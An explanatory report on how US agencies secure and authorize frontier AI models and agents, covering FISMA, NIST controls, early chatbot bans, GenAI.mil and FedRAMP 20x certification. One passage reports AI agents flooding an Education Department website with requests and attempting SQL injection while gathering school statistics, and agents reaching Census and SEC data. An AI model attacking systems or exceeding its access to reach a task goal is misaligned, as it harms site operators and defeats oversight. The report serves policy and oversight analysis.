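# Security and oversight requirements for frontier AI models in government agencies

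## What agencies are protecting and who sets the rules

Government agencies use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, to summarize documents, answer questions and write software. Some agencies now also let these models take actions inside official systems. The United States has the most detailed public rules for this use. Its information security law, which Congress wrote for all government computer systems, applies to AI models too. The White House and individual agencies have since added policies specifically for AI. Records law and agencies' contracts with AI companies impose further conditions.

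Two name changes can confuse readers of current American documents. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", though some agencies still use the old term (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The Defense Department also appears as the Department of War, which the Congressional Research Service describes as a secondary designation under a September 2025 executive order.

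### Chatbots and agents

Suppose a clerk in a benefits office pastes a four-page memo into a chatbot and asks for a half-page summary. The clerk reads the summary, corrects a date and sends it on. The model only returns text, so nothing in the office's files changes unless the clerk changes it.

The same model becomes an agent if the office gives it a login and a set of tools and lets it carry out a task on its own. Suppose the office assigns it a backlog of address changes. The model opens case files, runs a short program to match names against a database, updates the records and sends letters to claimants. It may take two hundred steps before a person looks at any of them.

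The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department body that writes the government's technical standards, makes much the same distinction. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes generative AI as creating text, images and other content in response to prompts, and agent systems as planning, adapting and taking action "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". A wrong answer from the clerk's chatbot does no harm until somebody relies on it, but the agent may already have entered its wrong answer in a case file or sent it in a letter.

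### What an agency can lose

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security defines the term as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. An AI model can damage any of these three properties.

Confidentiality means preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure, including those that protect personal privacy. An agent that copies a paragraph from one claimant's medical file into a letter to another claimant breaches it. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys information. The agent in the benefits office damages integrity if it writes an old address over a new one. Availability means timely and reliable access to information, and an agent can threaten it by making too many requests. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026)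 reports a finding by the research lab Transluce that AI agents looking for school statistics made more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department website on June 17, 2026. Traffic like this could lead to an outage, but the department found no evidence of an effect on its services.

OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its agents had reached data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). CBS News covered the same disclosure in *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. Reaching this data was a loss of confidentiality only if the agencies had restricted it, and much of the data they hold is public.

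The agents in these incidents came from outside, but an agent that an agency runs for its own purposes already has access through a valid login.

### Who answers for a system

The governing statute is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which replaced a 2002 law with the same initials. The U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* requires the head of each agency to provide protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that a security failure could cause. This duty extends to systems that a contractor operates on the agency's behalf. Agencies usually reach frontier models through a company's computers, and hiring the company does not relieve them of this responsibility.

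In practice the agency head delegates authority to enforce the requirements to the chief information officer. The chief information officer appoints a senior security officer, who must have information security as a primary duty. The agency must test the controls on every system in its inventory at least once a year, or more often depending on risk. If the agency has an Inspector General, that office separately evaluates the security program each year by testing a representative sample of systems. The agency must notify Congress of a major incident within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that one occurred. The yearly testing minimum suits a payroll database better than a model that the vendor may replace several times a year, though the law lets agencies test more often.

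### How an agency rates a system

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, provides a scale for judging what is "commensurate with the risk." As Radack (2004) explains in *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199*, the agency assesses each type of information in a system separately for how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity, and of availability.

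The impact is low if the harm would be limited, meaning the agency could still do its main work, but noticeably less well, and any damage or injury would be minor. It is moderate if the harm would be serious, with a significant loss of effectiveness or significant harm to individuals, short of death or life-threatening injury. It is high if the harm would be severe or catastrophic, such as deaths or an agency being unable to perform one of its primary functions.

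A system usually holds several types of information, so the highest rating in each column carries over to the system as a whole. Radack gives the example of a system for government purchasing:

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive contract information | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Routine administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| The purchasing system | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

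Officials would ordinarily call this a moderate system, after its highest rating.

The method first rates the information by the harm its loss would cause, without considering what the software can do with it. A chatbot that can only read the contract files and an agent that can rewrite them would probably get the same initial rating, so any difference in their treatment has to come from the next step, the choice of safeguards.

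### Controls and the authorization to operate

Those safeguards come from NIST Special Publication 800-53, which NIST describes as a comprehensive catalog of security and privacy safeguards, or controls. The controls cover areas such as audit, risk assessment and system monitoring. Each rating has a baseline, a starting set of controls. The agency adjusts that set to local threats and costs, records its reasons in a security plan, puts the controls in place, and assesses whether they work as intended. NIST revises the catalog from time to time. Release 5.2.0, which NIST (2025) issued in August of that year, mainly concerned the security of software updates and left the baselines unchanged.

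After the assessment, a senior official decides whether to grant an authorization to operate (ATO), which is formal permission for a system to run. Under the definition that federal agencies use, which NIST lists under *approval to operate*, the official must "explicitly accept the risk" to the agency, individuals and the nation, given the controls that the agency has agreed to implement. NIST's glossary describes this *authorizing official* as someone who formally assumes responsibility for running the system at an acceptable level of risk.

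An authorization to operate (ATO) records an official's decision to accept a system's known and estimated risks. It does not certify that the system is safe, though people often speak as if it does. An official can properly sign an ATO for a system with unsolved weaknesses, provided that the assessment describes them and the official judges the remaining risk acceptable. Its value therefore depends on whether the assessors looked for the right things, which is still in doubt for AI agents.

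NIST holds that agencies can manage risks to AI with methods similar to those for other software, adapted through overlays. An overlay modifies or supplements controls from NIST's general catalog for a particular technology. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project that began in 2025, is meant to cover chatbots, predictive software, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. According to *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), NIST plans to publish the volume on agents last of five and expects to finish the series in 2027. It had intended to issue drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026, but on October 20 its project page still offered only a concept paper and an annotated outline of the volume on predictive AI. An agency that authorizes an agent in the meantime has to adapt the general catalog itself.

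### Civilian systems and national security systems

Which rules apply to a system, and who enforces them, depends on whether the law classes it as civilian. Five bodies matter most for civilian systems.

- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, oversees agencies' security policies and issues government-wide policy on AI.
- NIST writes the standards and the control catalog.
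- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues binding directives to civilian agencies, collects their incident reports and hunts for intruders on their networks.
- The General Services Administration (GSA) buys technology for the whole government and houses FedRAMP, the program that certifies the security of cloud services.
- The National Archives decides how long agencies must keep their records and when they may destroy them.

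A national security system is one that an agency or its contractor uses for intelligence, for codes and ciphers related to national security, for commanding military forces or as part of a weapon. The U.S. Code also includes systems that are critical to military or intelligence missions, and systems that handle classified information under classified procedures at all times. Routine administrative systems, such as payroll, do not count as mission-critical. Because the definition applies to systems rather than whole agencies, a military personnel office may run ordinary unclassified software and a civilian department may run a classified network. Under the U.S. Code's *National security systems*, agency heads are responsible for the security of these systems too.

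President Trump reorganized the rules for them in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which rescinded directives from 1990 and 2022. Two bodies lead on this side:

- The Committee on National Security Systems, whose members represent the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, OMB and the National Security Agency (NSA), sets baseline requirements that every owner of such a system must follow.
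- The NSA, whose director serves as National Manager for these systems, sets minimum requirements for their cryptography, assesses their defenses and can issue emergency directives.

The two sides overlap. NIST's standards apply to national security systems as a minimum unless the Committee provides otherwise. OMB, with the NSA's support, oversees most civilian agencies that run such systems, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists as one aim giving these agencies' systems a defense comparable to that of military and intelligence systems. The line between the two sides is also not always clear, and the memorandum required the Committee to set up a working group to "deconflict" civilian agencies' lists of which systems fall on which side.

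### Securing the system and judging the model

Civilian AI policy adds a second distinction. OMB's main memorandum on the subject, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by its director Vought (2025), applies to the functions of a system that rely on AI "rather than to the entirety of an information system". It leaves general questions about information systems to other policies and excludes AI that forms part of a national security system. Its strictest requirements concern high-impact AI, which can seriously affect people's rights or safety. In a footnote, Vought advises agencies to update their authorization and monitoring processes, where necessary, to suit AI. He thus acknowledges that the older processes may not suit AI, but he gives little guidance on how to change them.

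Securing the system around a model is a different task from establishing that the model behaves acceptably, and an agency can succeed at one while failing at the other. In the Education Department episode, according to Bot Mutiny, the agents' activity included a basic SQL injection attempt, which hides database commands in what looks like an ordinary request. Transluce thought the data the agents were after matched a question about school counselors and race-related bullying in a Google test of AI research skills, but it did not confidently attribute the attempt to OpenAI. The department reported no sign of compromise, so its security appears to have held. The agents' behavior was still unacceptable, because searching for school statistics does not justify attacking the website that holds them.

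The reverse also happens. A model may answer every question properly while an intruder copies the conversations from a badly protected server.

Misbehavior here means harmful or forbidden action that comes from the model itself, not from an error, misuse by a person, or takeover by an attacker. Security law is hardest to apply to misbehavior when the agent belongs to the agency. If an agent with a valid login deletes case files it was instructed to keep, nobody has broken in. The legal definition of an incident covers threats to information "without lawful authority", and also violations of security or acceptable use policies. The deletion probably counts as an incident under the second part, but only if it violated such a policy at the agency.

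The two tasks need different evidence as well. An assessor can inspect a server to see whether its data are encrypted or whether an account has permission to delete files. Judging a model's behavior requires observing the model in many situations, including ones the agency did not foresee. Good controls still help, because an agent without permission to delete files is much less able to delete them, but the official who signs the authorization cannot use those controls to estimate how often the agent will try.

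## From bans to approved use, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within six months federal agencies had begun to block it. By September 2026, more than half of the Defense Department's three million personnel had used a frontier model through an official portal. The shift from bans to approved use was uneven. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), for example, conditionally approved ChatGPT in late 2023 but was blocking it for all employees by May 2025.

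### The early restrictions

In early May 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told staff it was blocking ChatGPT and similar sites. In a memo quoted by Federal News Network, the agency called this an "interim decision" and cited "potential data breaches, identity theft, financial fraud or inadvertent release of privileged information". FedScoop's *How risky is ChatGPT?*, which compared 18 agencies' policies in early 2024, reports that employees with a "compelling" use could seek an exception from the information security officer.

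GSA followed on June 9, 2023, when its chief information officer, David Shive, issued a letter blocking public chatbots on the agency's network and devices. He allowed exceptions for research and for questions that used only public information. Staff who wanted an exception had to submit a form describing the intended use. They could not enter work products, email or any other nonpublic data, and they had to manually review any code or publishable text the chatbot produced.

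Shive also set terms for models that GSA might run itself. Such a model would need an authorization to operate, plus specific permission to handle personal information or have privileged access to GSA systems. Few people were giving language models that kind of access in mid-2023, but agents often need it, so this part of the letter has remained more relevant than the block.

Other agencies imposed similar restrictions. The Agriculture Department rated ChatGPT's risk as "high" and in October 2023 prohibited its employees and contractors from using generative AI in their official work. OpenAI disputed the relevance of a software vulnerability the department had cited. The Social Security Administration temporarily blocked the technology on its devices, and Veterans Affairs kept ChatGPT off its network.

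The Energy Department blocked ChatGPT but made exceptions for business needs. In FedScoop's *More federal agencies join in temporarily blocking or banning ChatGPT*, a department spokesperson said the block had given the chief information officer's staff an "opportunity to remind all AI tool users" of existing policies. By then the department had also opened a sandbox, a secure environment for testing AI models, and made agreements with Microsoft and Google to supply the models.

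These agencies objected mainly to public services that ran on outside computers, but on September 29, 2023, the Space Force's technology chief, Lisa Costa, barred members from using government data in any generative AI tool without formal approval. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban* reports that a spokesperson called this a "temporary, strategic pause" and that guidance might follow within about 30 days. The pause also affected Ask Sage, a tool on government clouds that about 500 Space Force members had used, according to its founder.

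Costa's stated reason was "data aggregation risks", as Reuters reported in KSL's *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT*. These are risks that harmless facts can reveal something sensitive when combined. For example, a few thousand questions about spare parts from the same base might reveal which satellites are out of service. But Costa also wrote in the memo that the technology would "undoubtedly revolutionize our workforce".

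### The House of Representatives

Congress, which is not an executive agency, sets security rules for its own staff. The House allowed limited chatbot use rather than blocking it completely. In *Only ChatGPT Plus Chat Bot Authorized for Use with Non-Sensitive Data*, its chief administrative officer, Szpindor (2023), told offices on June 23, 2023, that they could use only the paid version of ChatGPT, then $20 a month. They could experiment with it but not build it into their regular work, and they could paste in only text that was already public.

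Szpindor also required staff to turn on privacy settings that kept their conversations out of OpenAI's training data. Those settings were off by default, so protecting House data depended on each user turning them on, which is a weak safeguard for an institution with thousands of staff. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, objected to the restrictions and said congressional staff should be free to use AI tools for whatever purposes they saw fit, according to FedScoop's *Congressional AI proponent Ted Lieu pushes back on ChatGPT restrictions*.

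In March 2024 the House blocked Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and removed it from all House Windows computers. The reason, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2024), was "the threat of leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services". The order applied only to the commercial version. Szpindor's office promised to evaluate a government version once Microsoft had one, and Microsoft said it would deliver such tools later that year. In September 2025 House leaders announced that they would offer Copilot to staff with stronger data protections.

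### DeepSeek and exclusion by country of origin

Governments have treated DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, differently. Its chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, and that month the U.S. Navy told personnel not to use it, citing concerns that included the model's origin. Taiwan's digital ministry gave government agencies a similar instruction within days. On February 4, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal departments to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices.

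These orders affect employees much as EPA's block did, since the site does not load, but they leave the vendor far fewer options. OpenAI could meet most of EPA's objections by offering a better contract and separate servers, and it later offered both. DeepSeek can do little about being a Chinese company, subject to Chinese law and to demands from Chinese authorities for its data. An exclusion based on origin also has no natural end, unlike a pause such as the Space Force's, which ends when the rules are ready.

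The case for exclusion is strongest against DeepSeek's own website and app, which send whatever a user types to the company's servers. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. An agency that ran those weights on its own isolated computers would send no data to China. It would still have to check whether training had left the model with hidden flaws or a political slant, risks that blocking a website does not address.

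### Conditional permission and in-house chatbots

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright. It asked them to limit access where necessary and to write guidelines for particular uses. Some agencies had already started, including the Education Department, which had conditionally approved public tools that month.

DHS then conditionally approved ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2. Employees had to complete training and obtain approval, and they could use the tools only with public information. The State Department was more permissive. It did not ban any type of software outright, and it allowed generative AI tools for unclassified information while it worked to change vendors' terms of service to meet its security standards.

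A rule that allows only public information is easy to defend but not very useful, because most office work involves unpublished drafts, emails and case files. Several agencies therefore built their own chatbots. The Air Force launched NIPRGPT in 2024, naming it after the military's unclassified network. The Department of Homeland Security introduced DHSChat, the State Department introduced StateChat, and GSA followed with GSAi in 2025. These chatbots usually run a commercial or openly available model on computers the agency has authorized, and staff use them through the agency's own web page. Staff can enter at least some internal material because it stays on systems the agency has already assessed.

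The in-house tools never reached a large share of the military. Roughly 80,000 people in the Defense Department were using generative AI before its current platform, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). James Mazol, a senior research official in the department, told a conference that the earlier tools were "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. His description is not neutral, because he was promoting their replacement. Still, an agency's small team would plausibly struggle to keep pace with companies that release new models every few months.

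### Dollar licenses and a shared test platform

The second Trump administration made AI adoption an explicit goal. In April 2025 OMB issued rules on using and buying AI that the White House said would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". In the following months GSA signed agreements with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic through OneGov, its program for negotiating government-wide discounts. Each company charged about a dollar or less per agency for an initial period. MeriTalk reports that FedRAMP also began to prioritize chatbots for everyday federal work.

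A one-dollar price takes budget out of the decision but does not make the product more secure. An agency that accepts the offer still has to authorize the system and decide which data staff may enter. The low price may also weaken the agency's bargaining position later, because once thousands of employees have built their routines around one company's assistant, the agency will find it hard to refuse the full price. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) concludes that there is no free lunch, comparing the OneGov agreements with Microsoft's offer of a "free" security upgrade to government customers after the cyberattacks of the early 2020s.

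GSA's other measure partly addresses this problem. In August 2025 it launched USAi, a shared platform on which agencies can try models from several vendors before buying any. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) says that agencies can compare vendors' tools side by side, view dashboards of performance and use, and pay nothing up front. GSA also promises that agencies can explore models "without exposing sensitive data". An agency can learn from a trial whether a model summarizes its documents well, but it would learn much less about how the model behaves with a login and permission to change files, unless it tested for that.

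### GenAI.mil

The largest deployment is GenAI.mil, which the Defense Department opened on December 9, 2025, with a government version of Google's Gemini. The department had already awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all personnel to log in and learn the system immediately, and wrote that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day". Two years earlier, the Space Force had told its members to keep government data out of generative AI tools.

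The launch was abrupt, with a pop-up appearing on workers' screens that contained a link and the words "I want YOU to use AI." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that a senior Army official and others in the same office wondered whether somebody had hacked their computers. Their suspicion was reasonable, since security training teaches people to avoid unexpected pop-ups with links. DefenseScoop reports that users and experts raised security, safety and ethical concerns about the speed of the rollout.

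The department added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026. OpenAI had announced its part almost seven months earlier in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Staff may use both with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. OpenAI does not train its models on what staff enter. Anthropic's Claude was not included, after a dispute between Anthropic and the department over limits on military use.

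Official figures for the platform's use have grown quickly but are inconsistent. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, put the number of users at 1.5 million (DefenseScoop, 2026). In announcing a change that took effect on June 26, the Department of War (2026) reported that more than 1.6 million people had used it at some point. By the end of August the figure was 1.7 million. Mazol repeated that figure on September 22 and added that about half a million people seemed to be using generative AI "pretty much every day".

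That same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that figure from the department's top AI officer. It conflicts with the reported total of 1.7 million people who had ever used the platform. One of the figures may be out of date, or the officials may be counting different things, such as accounts and people. The starting point is also uncertain, because Michael dated the 80,000 earlier users to December 2025, while Mazol dated them to the start of the administration, eleven months earlier.

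Outsiders have little to check these numbers against. GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes that the Defense Department is exempt from the inventories of AI uses that other agencies must submit. The half-million figure, about one person in six, is probably the most informative because it measures habitual use. The larger totals include anyone who followed the link once.

Users have also built agents on the platform. A senior official put the number at 100,000 in April 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and by June the department was citing hundreds of thousands. It is unclear from these figures how many agents are still running or what they can do. Many may be little more than chatbots with saved instructions, while others could have access to files and tools, and this difference matters more for security than the total. At the September conference, Cameron Stanley, the department's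 chief digital and AI officer, said the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents.

### How well the case for blocking has held up

The agencies that blocked public chatbots in 2023 reasoned roughly that employees would paste sensitive information into them, and that the agencies had no contract preventing the companies from keeping or reusing it. They also considered the answers too unreliable for official work, and concluded that the benefit did not justify the risk and that the tools should be blocked until something better existed.

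Approved tools have mostly resolved the concern about contracts. An EPA employee who used ChatGPT in 2023 was covered by OpenAI's consumer terms, whereas the military version comes with a commitment that data will stay in its own environment. An agency still has to trust the company to keep that commitment or find a way to check.

Approved tools have not made employees more careful. People probably paste more sensitive material into an approved tool than into a public one, because they have permission to. The approved tool changes where the material goes, which is an improvement if the destination is secure. But it may worsen the Space Force's aggregation problem, because the questions of 1.7 million defense personnel, collected in one place, would be far more useful to a foreign intelligence service than the scattered queries of a few thousand early users.

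Approval does even less to make models reliable. In 2023 NASA cited limited accuracy as a risk and kept language models out of its production workflows, and a Pentagon spokesperson mentioned "valid concerns" about whether their answers could be traced and trusted. Models have improved greatly since then because of the companies' research, but moving a model to a government server does not make its answers more accurate. GSA's original remedy was to have an employee check the output by hand. This works for a paragraph of text but is much harder when an agent has completed two hundred steps before anyone looks.

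The argument for blocking public chatbots holds only if a block keeps agency data out of them. Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief, argued in 2023 that it does the opposite. When an agency bans these tools on its own equipment, he told Air & Space Forces Magazine, "it's going to push people to use their personal device". The agency then loses the data without any chance of noticing. Chaillan had a commercial interest, as he had designed Ask Sage, and he gave no figures for how many people did this. The effect he described is still plausible, but it is hard to measure because an agency cannot see what its staff type into their own phones.

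Madhu Gottumukkala became acting director of CISA, the agency that defends civilian networks, in May 2025, when DHS was blocking ChatGPT for all its employees. That summer he uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. Politico first reported the uploads on January 27, 2026, and TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) covered them the next day. Mediaite's *Trump's Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT* reports that the uploads set off several security alerts and led to an internal review at DHS.

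But Gottumukkala had special access, which he had requested from CISA's chief information officer soon after he arrived. CISA described the permission as "short-term and limited". He did not use a personal account to get around the block, so the case is poor evidence that bans drive people to their own devices. It better supports the first premise of the agencies' argument, that staff will paste in things they should not, and it suggests that this includes people whose work requires them to know the risks. DHS also had its own chatbot by then, so an approved alternative did not remove the demand for the public one.

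The alerts give Chaillan some indirect support. DHS learned of the uploads because its security systems detected them, and it probably would not have if the director had used his own phone at home. The weak point was the exception for ChatGPT, which relied on the user's judgment when it could have included a technical limit, such as a filter that stops file uploads. EPA, GSA and Energy also allowed exceptions to their blocks, and GSA required a form describing the intended use.

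On February 5, 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, sent Gottumukkala a letter with eight questions, including why he had needed the public version, what guidance he had received on the scope of his access, and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the documents (Grassley, 2026).

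## Security certification of AI cloud services

An agency that approves a chatbot usually relies on a security review that someone else has already done. FedRAMP, GSA's program for certifying cloud services, exists so that many agencies can use one review instead of each conducting its own.

For years FedRAMP was too slow for products that change every few months. The program describes itself as "operating in crisis" in late 2024, when reviews took more than a year and sometimes almost two (FedRAMP, 2025). It had approved just over 350 services in 13 years.

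### From the boundary to the agency's signature

The company that sells the service, which FedRAMP calls the provider, first defines the service's boundary. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires the boundary to include everything likely to handle agencies' data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. For a chatbot, that would mean the web servers, the stored conversations and the machines that run the model. If the provider relies on another company for part of the service, it must justify doing so and explain how it limits the risk.

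The boundary excludes software that the provider delivers separately for an agency to install on its own computers, unless the provider fully manages it. The rule does not mention the computers used to train the model. Training shapes everything a model later does, but a provider could reasonably leave those computers out because they may never handle agency data.

Next, the provider shows how it meets the security requirements. On the older route, called Rev5 after the fifth revision of NIST's control catalog, the requirements are the controls in the baseline for the chosen level. Providers traditionally described these controls in a long document called the system security plan.

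An outside assessor then checks the provider's claims. According to FedRAMP (2026), for most certifications the assessment must be no more than three months old when the provider applies, and the provider must have confirmed its own paperwork within the previous seven days. In its assessment guidance, FedRAMP asks assessors to state what they examined, what evidence they found, and where the service failed or the result remained in dispute.

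FedRAMP reviews the package and decides whether to certify the service. Until 2026 it called the result an authorization, which many people took to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* cites this confusion as the reason for the new name. Each agency must still sign its own authorization to operate (ATO) for the system that uses the service. If the benefits office connects a certified chatbot to its case files, FedRAMP has reviewed the chatbot, but the agency is responsible for the connection.

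The provider must then keep its certification. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires an assessor to examine the service again at least once a year. Between assessments, the provider publishes regular reports for its customers. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) requires an agency to alert FedRAMP if those reports raise concerns serious enough that it may stop using the service. FedRAMP used to call this stage continuous monitoring, but found that most people understood the term to mean "vulnerability scans", so it now calls the provider's part ongoing certification. Agencies must still do their own continuous monitoring.

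### What 20x changed

GSA announced a faster approval route, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. FedRAMP initially approved 12 of the 26 submissions in the new route's first pilot phase. Across all routes, it approved 144 services in the year to September 2025, up from an earlier average of about 27 a year. Most of the 144 probably came through the older route, as FedRAMP cleared its backlog.

The pilot ended with the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which opened 20x to any provider. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) gives August 3 as the opening date for entry-level applications and August 31 for the next two classes. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, but existing Rev5 certifications will remain active until at least the end of 2028.

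A provider on the 20x route does not need an agency sponsor. On the main Rev5 route, one agency has to complete its own authorization first and send FedRAMP the signed letter. This requirement has kept out companies that could not find an agency willing to do the work. The advantage of a sponsor is that at least one agency has examined the service closely for its own use before anyone else relies on it. Under 20x, a provider may receive its certificate before it has its first customer.

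Instead of a written plan, a FedRAMP 20x provider reports on key security indicators, short statements of what should be true of a secure service. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 in ten areas, from staff training to recovery after an outage. Each technical indicator maps to controls in NIST's catalog. The provider is meant to show that each statement holds, using automatic measurement as far as possible.

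Classes A to D replace the older levels, and the higher classes require more of this measurement.

| Class | Nearest older level | Automated checks for each indicator |
|---|---|---|
| A | None (entry level) | Optional |
| B | Low | At least one, recommended |
| C | Moderate | At least two, required |
| D | High | At least four, required |

People also used to confuse the rating of a cloud service with an agency's rating of its own system. The new letters describe only the service that the agency buys, and the agency still rates its own system as low, moderate or high.

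Class A requires much less than the other classes. The provider addresses seven of the 46 indicators and submits a recent review from another scheme, but does not need a new FedRAMP assessment. The review can be a SOC 2 Type II report, which is a private-sector audit of how a company's security controls worked over a period of months. Once a Class A service has a federal customer, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class, according to FedRAMP (2026). An agency could therefore use an AI service for a year or more on evidence that the provider gathered mainly for private customers.

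Class D is not open yet. FedRAMP published draft requirements for a pilot on October 15, 2026.

### One indicator in detail

One of the indicators calls for secure passwordless login where feasible, such as with a physical key, and otherwise for strong passwords combined with a second login step that resists phishing.

Suppose a chatbot company with 2,000 staff accounts applies for Class C. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) sets out what the company must submit. The company first explains briefly what it measures and why. Class C requires two automated checks, so the company might write two programs that run every night. One reads the login system's settings and counts the accounts that could still log in with only a password. The other reads the day's login records and counts the people who logged in that way.

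The count from the settings can disagree with the count from the login records. For example, the settings might require a physical key for all 2,000 accounts, while the records show three password logins through an old administrative page that was left open. Checking only the settings would miss those logins.

The company also states how often each program runs. It confirms that the measures demonstrate the indicator, that the automation is accurate, and that everything is in place and working. It then attaches summaries of the results for the past 30 days and for up to a year, along with every daily figure it has for that year.

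Daily figures are better evidence than a sentence in a security plan. "All staff use physical keys" may have been true when it was written, but a reader cannot tell when it stopped being true. The daily figures show the three password logins on the date they happened.

But the company still chooses what to count. If its programs leave out contractors' accounts, it can report a perfect score while contractors log in with weak passwords. The assessor has to read the programs to find that gap. Schellman, a firm that performs these assessments, reports that its assessors now review scripts and code live with the provider. It also finds that most providers are only "partially automated", so much of the evidence is still prose, including the detailed accounts assessors have to write of where the automation stops.

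### The priority track for chatbots

GSA announced in August 2025 that FedRAMP would move certain AI services to the front of the queue. The council of agencies' chief information officers had asked for this in a letter on August 12. The track was for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely, and FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria for a service to qualify:

- It had to offer the features that large organizations need to manage users, including single sign-on, automatic creation and removal of accounts, permissions that depend on a person's role, and real-time analytics.
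- It had to guarantee separation and protection of data, so that nothing a model learned from a customer's data would leave that customer's environment without permission.
- At least five large agencies had to want it, or the chief information officers' council had to recommend it.
- Agencies had to be able to buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a standing set of government-wide contracts.
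- The provider had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

The criteria cover administration, data, demand, purchasing and speed, but not the accuracy of the model's answers or how it behaves. GSA acknowledged that the focus on AI would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects.

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service to qualify, in early September 2025, and the only one on FedRAMP's list. OpenAI had earlier discussed the certification process with USAID, its first enterprise customer in government, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*. The administration then dismantled USAID, which shows the risk of a plan that depends on one agency.

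OpenAI planned to complete the Low level by early November. The government shut down for six weeks that autumn. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an authorization at the higher Moderate level for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets agencies build the models into their own software. This came almost eight months after the listing, much longer than the two months in the criteria but still faster than the old process.

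### Where the main products stand

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, received the first full Class C certification in autumn 2026. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the certification allows GSA and the Agriculture Department to use the company's enterprise product and API. A "full" certification means that the service meets the new Consolidated Rules. OpenAI's certificate now counts as a pilot Class C, and Google's Gemini for Government has a pilot Class B. The Consolidated Rules become mandatory for existing certificates on January 1, 2027, though some of the rules include a grace period until the next assessment.

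Anthropic has begun the certification process for one of its own products but had no 20x certification by early November. A company without its own certification may still serve agencies through another firm's certified cloud.

On November 3, 2026, Will counted seven Class A certifications, 12 pilot certifications in Class B and about 14 in Class C, in addition to Perplexity's. No service had a full Class B certification or any Class D certification. Nearly 100 products had started the process. FedRAMP wrote on its blog that agencies already use the pilot services widely, but acknowledged that it lacks the data to show this.

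Gemini's pilot Class B reflects the level of security evidence that Google submitted for that service. The letters do not rank the models, so an agency cannot use them to judge whether Gemini summarizes a case file better or worse than ChatGPT.

### What certification does not test

None of the 46 indicators measures how a model behaves, though a few come close. One calls for cryptographic checks that nobody has tampered with the service's components, which could confirm that the model on the government's servers is the one the company released. Another calls for limits on the permissions of all accounts, including software accounts. An agent running on an unaltered model, with a proper login and narrow permissions, could satisfy both and still enter the wrong address in a claimant's file.

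An agency therefore cannot learn from a Class C certificate how often a model invents facts, whether it follows instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document, or whether an agent stops when it meets an obstacle or looks for a way around it. The agency would need to settle these questions before using the model for real work. Perplexity, for example, promotes answers with cited sources inside its certified environment. The certification covers the environment, but the agency still has to find out how often the sources support the answers.

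There is a reasonable case for leaving model behavior out of FedRAMP certification. FedRAMP works because its findings transfer from one agency to another. A provider that encrypts stored data, for example, does so for every customer. A model's behavior depends much more on the task, instructions and tools that each agency gives it, so testing it on benefits letters may reveal little about how it handles satellite maintenance. FedRAMP also certifies many kinds of cloud services, and its assessors specialize in security.

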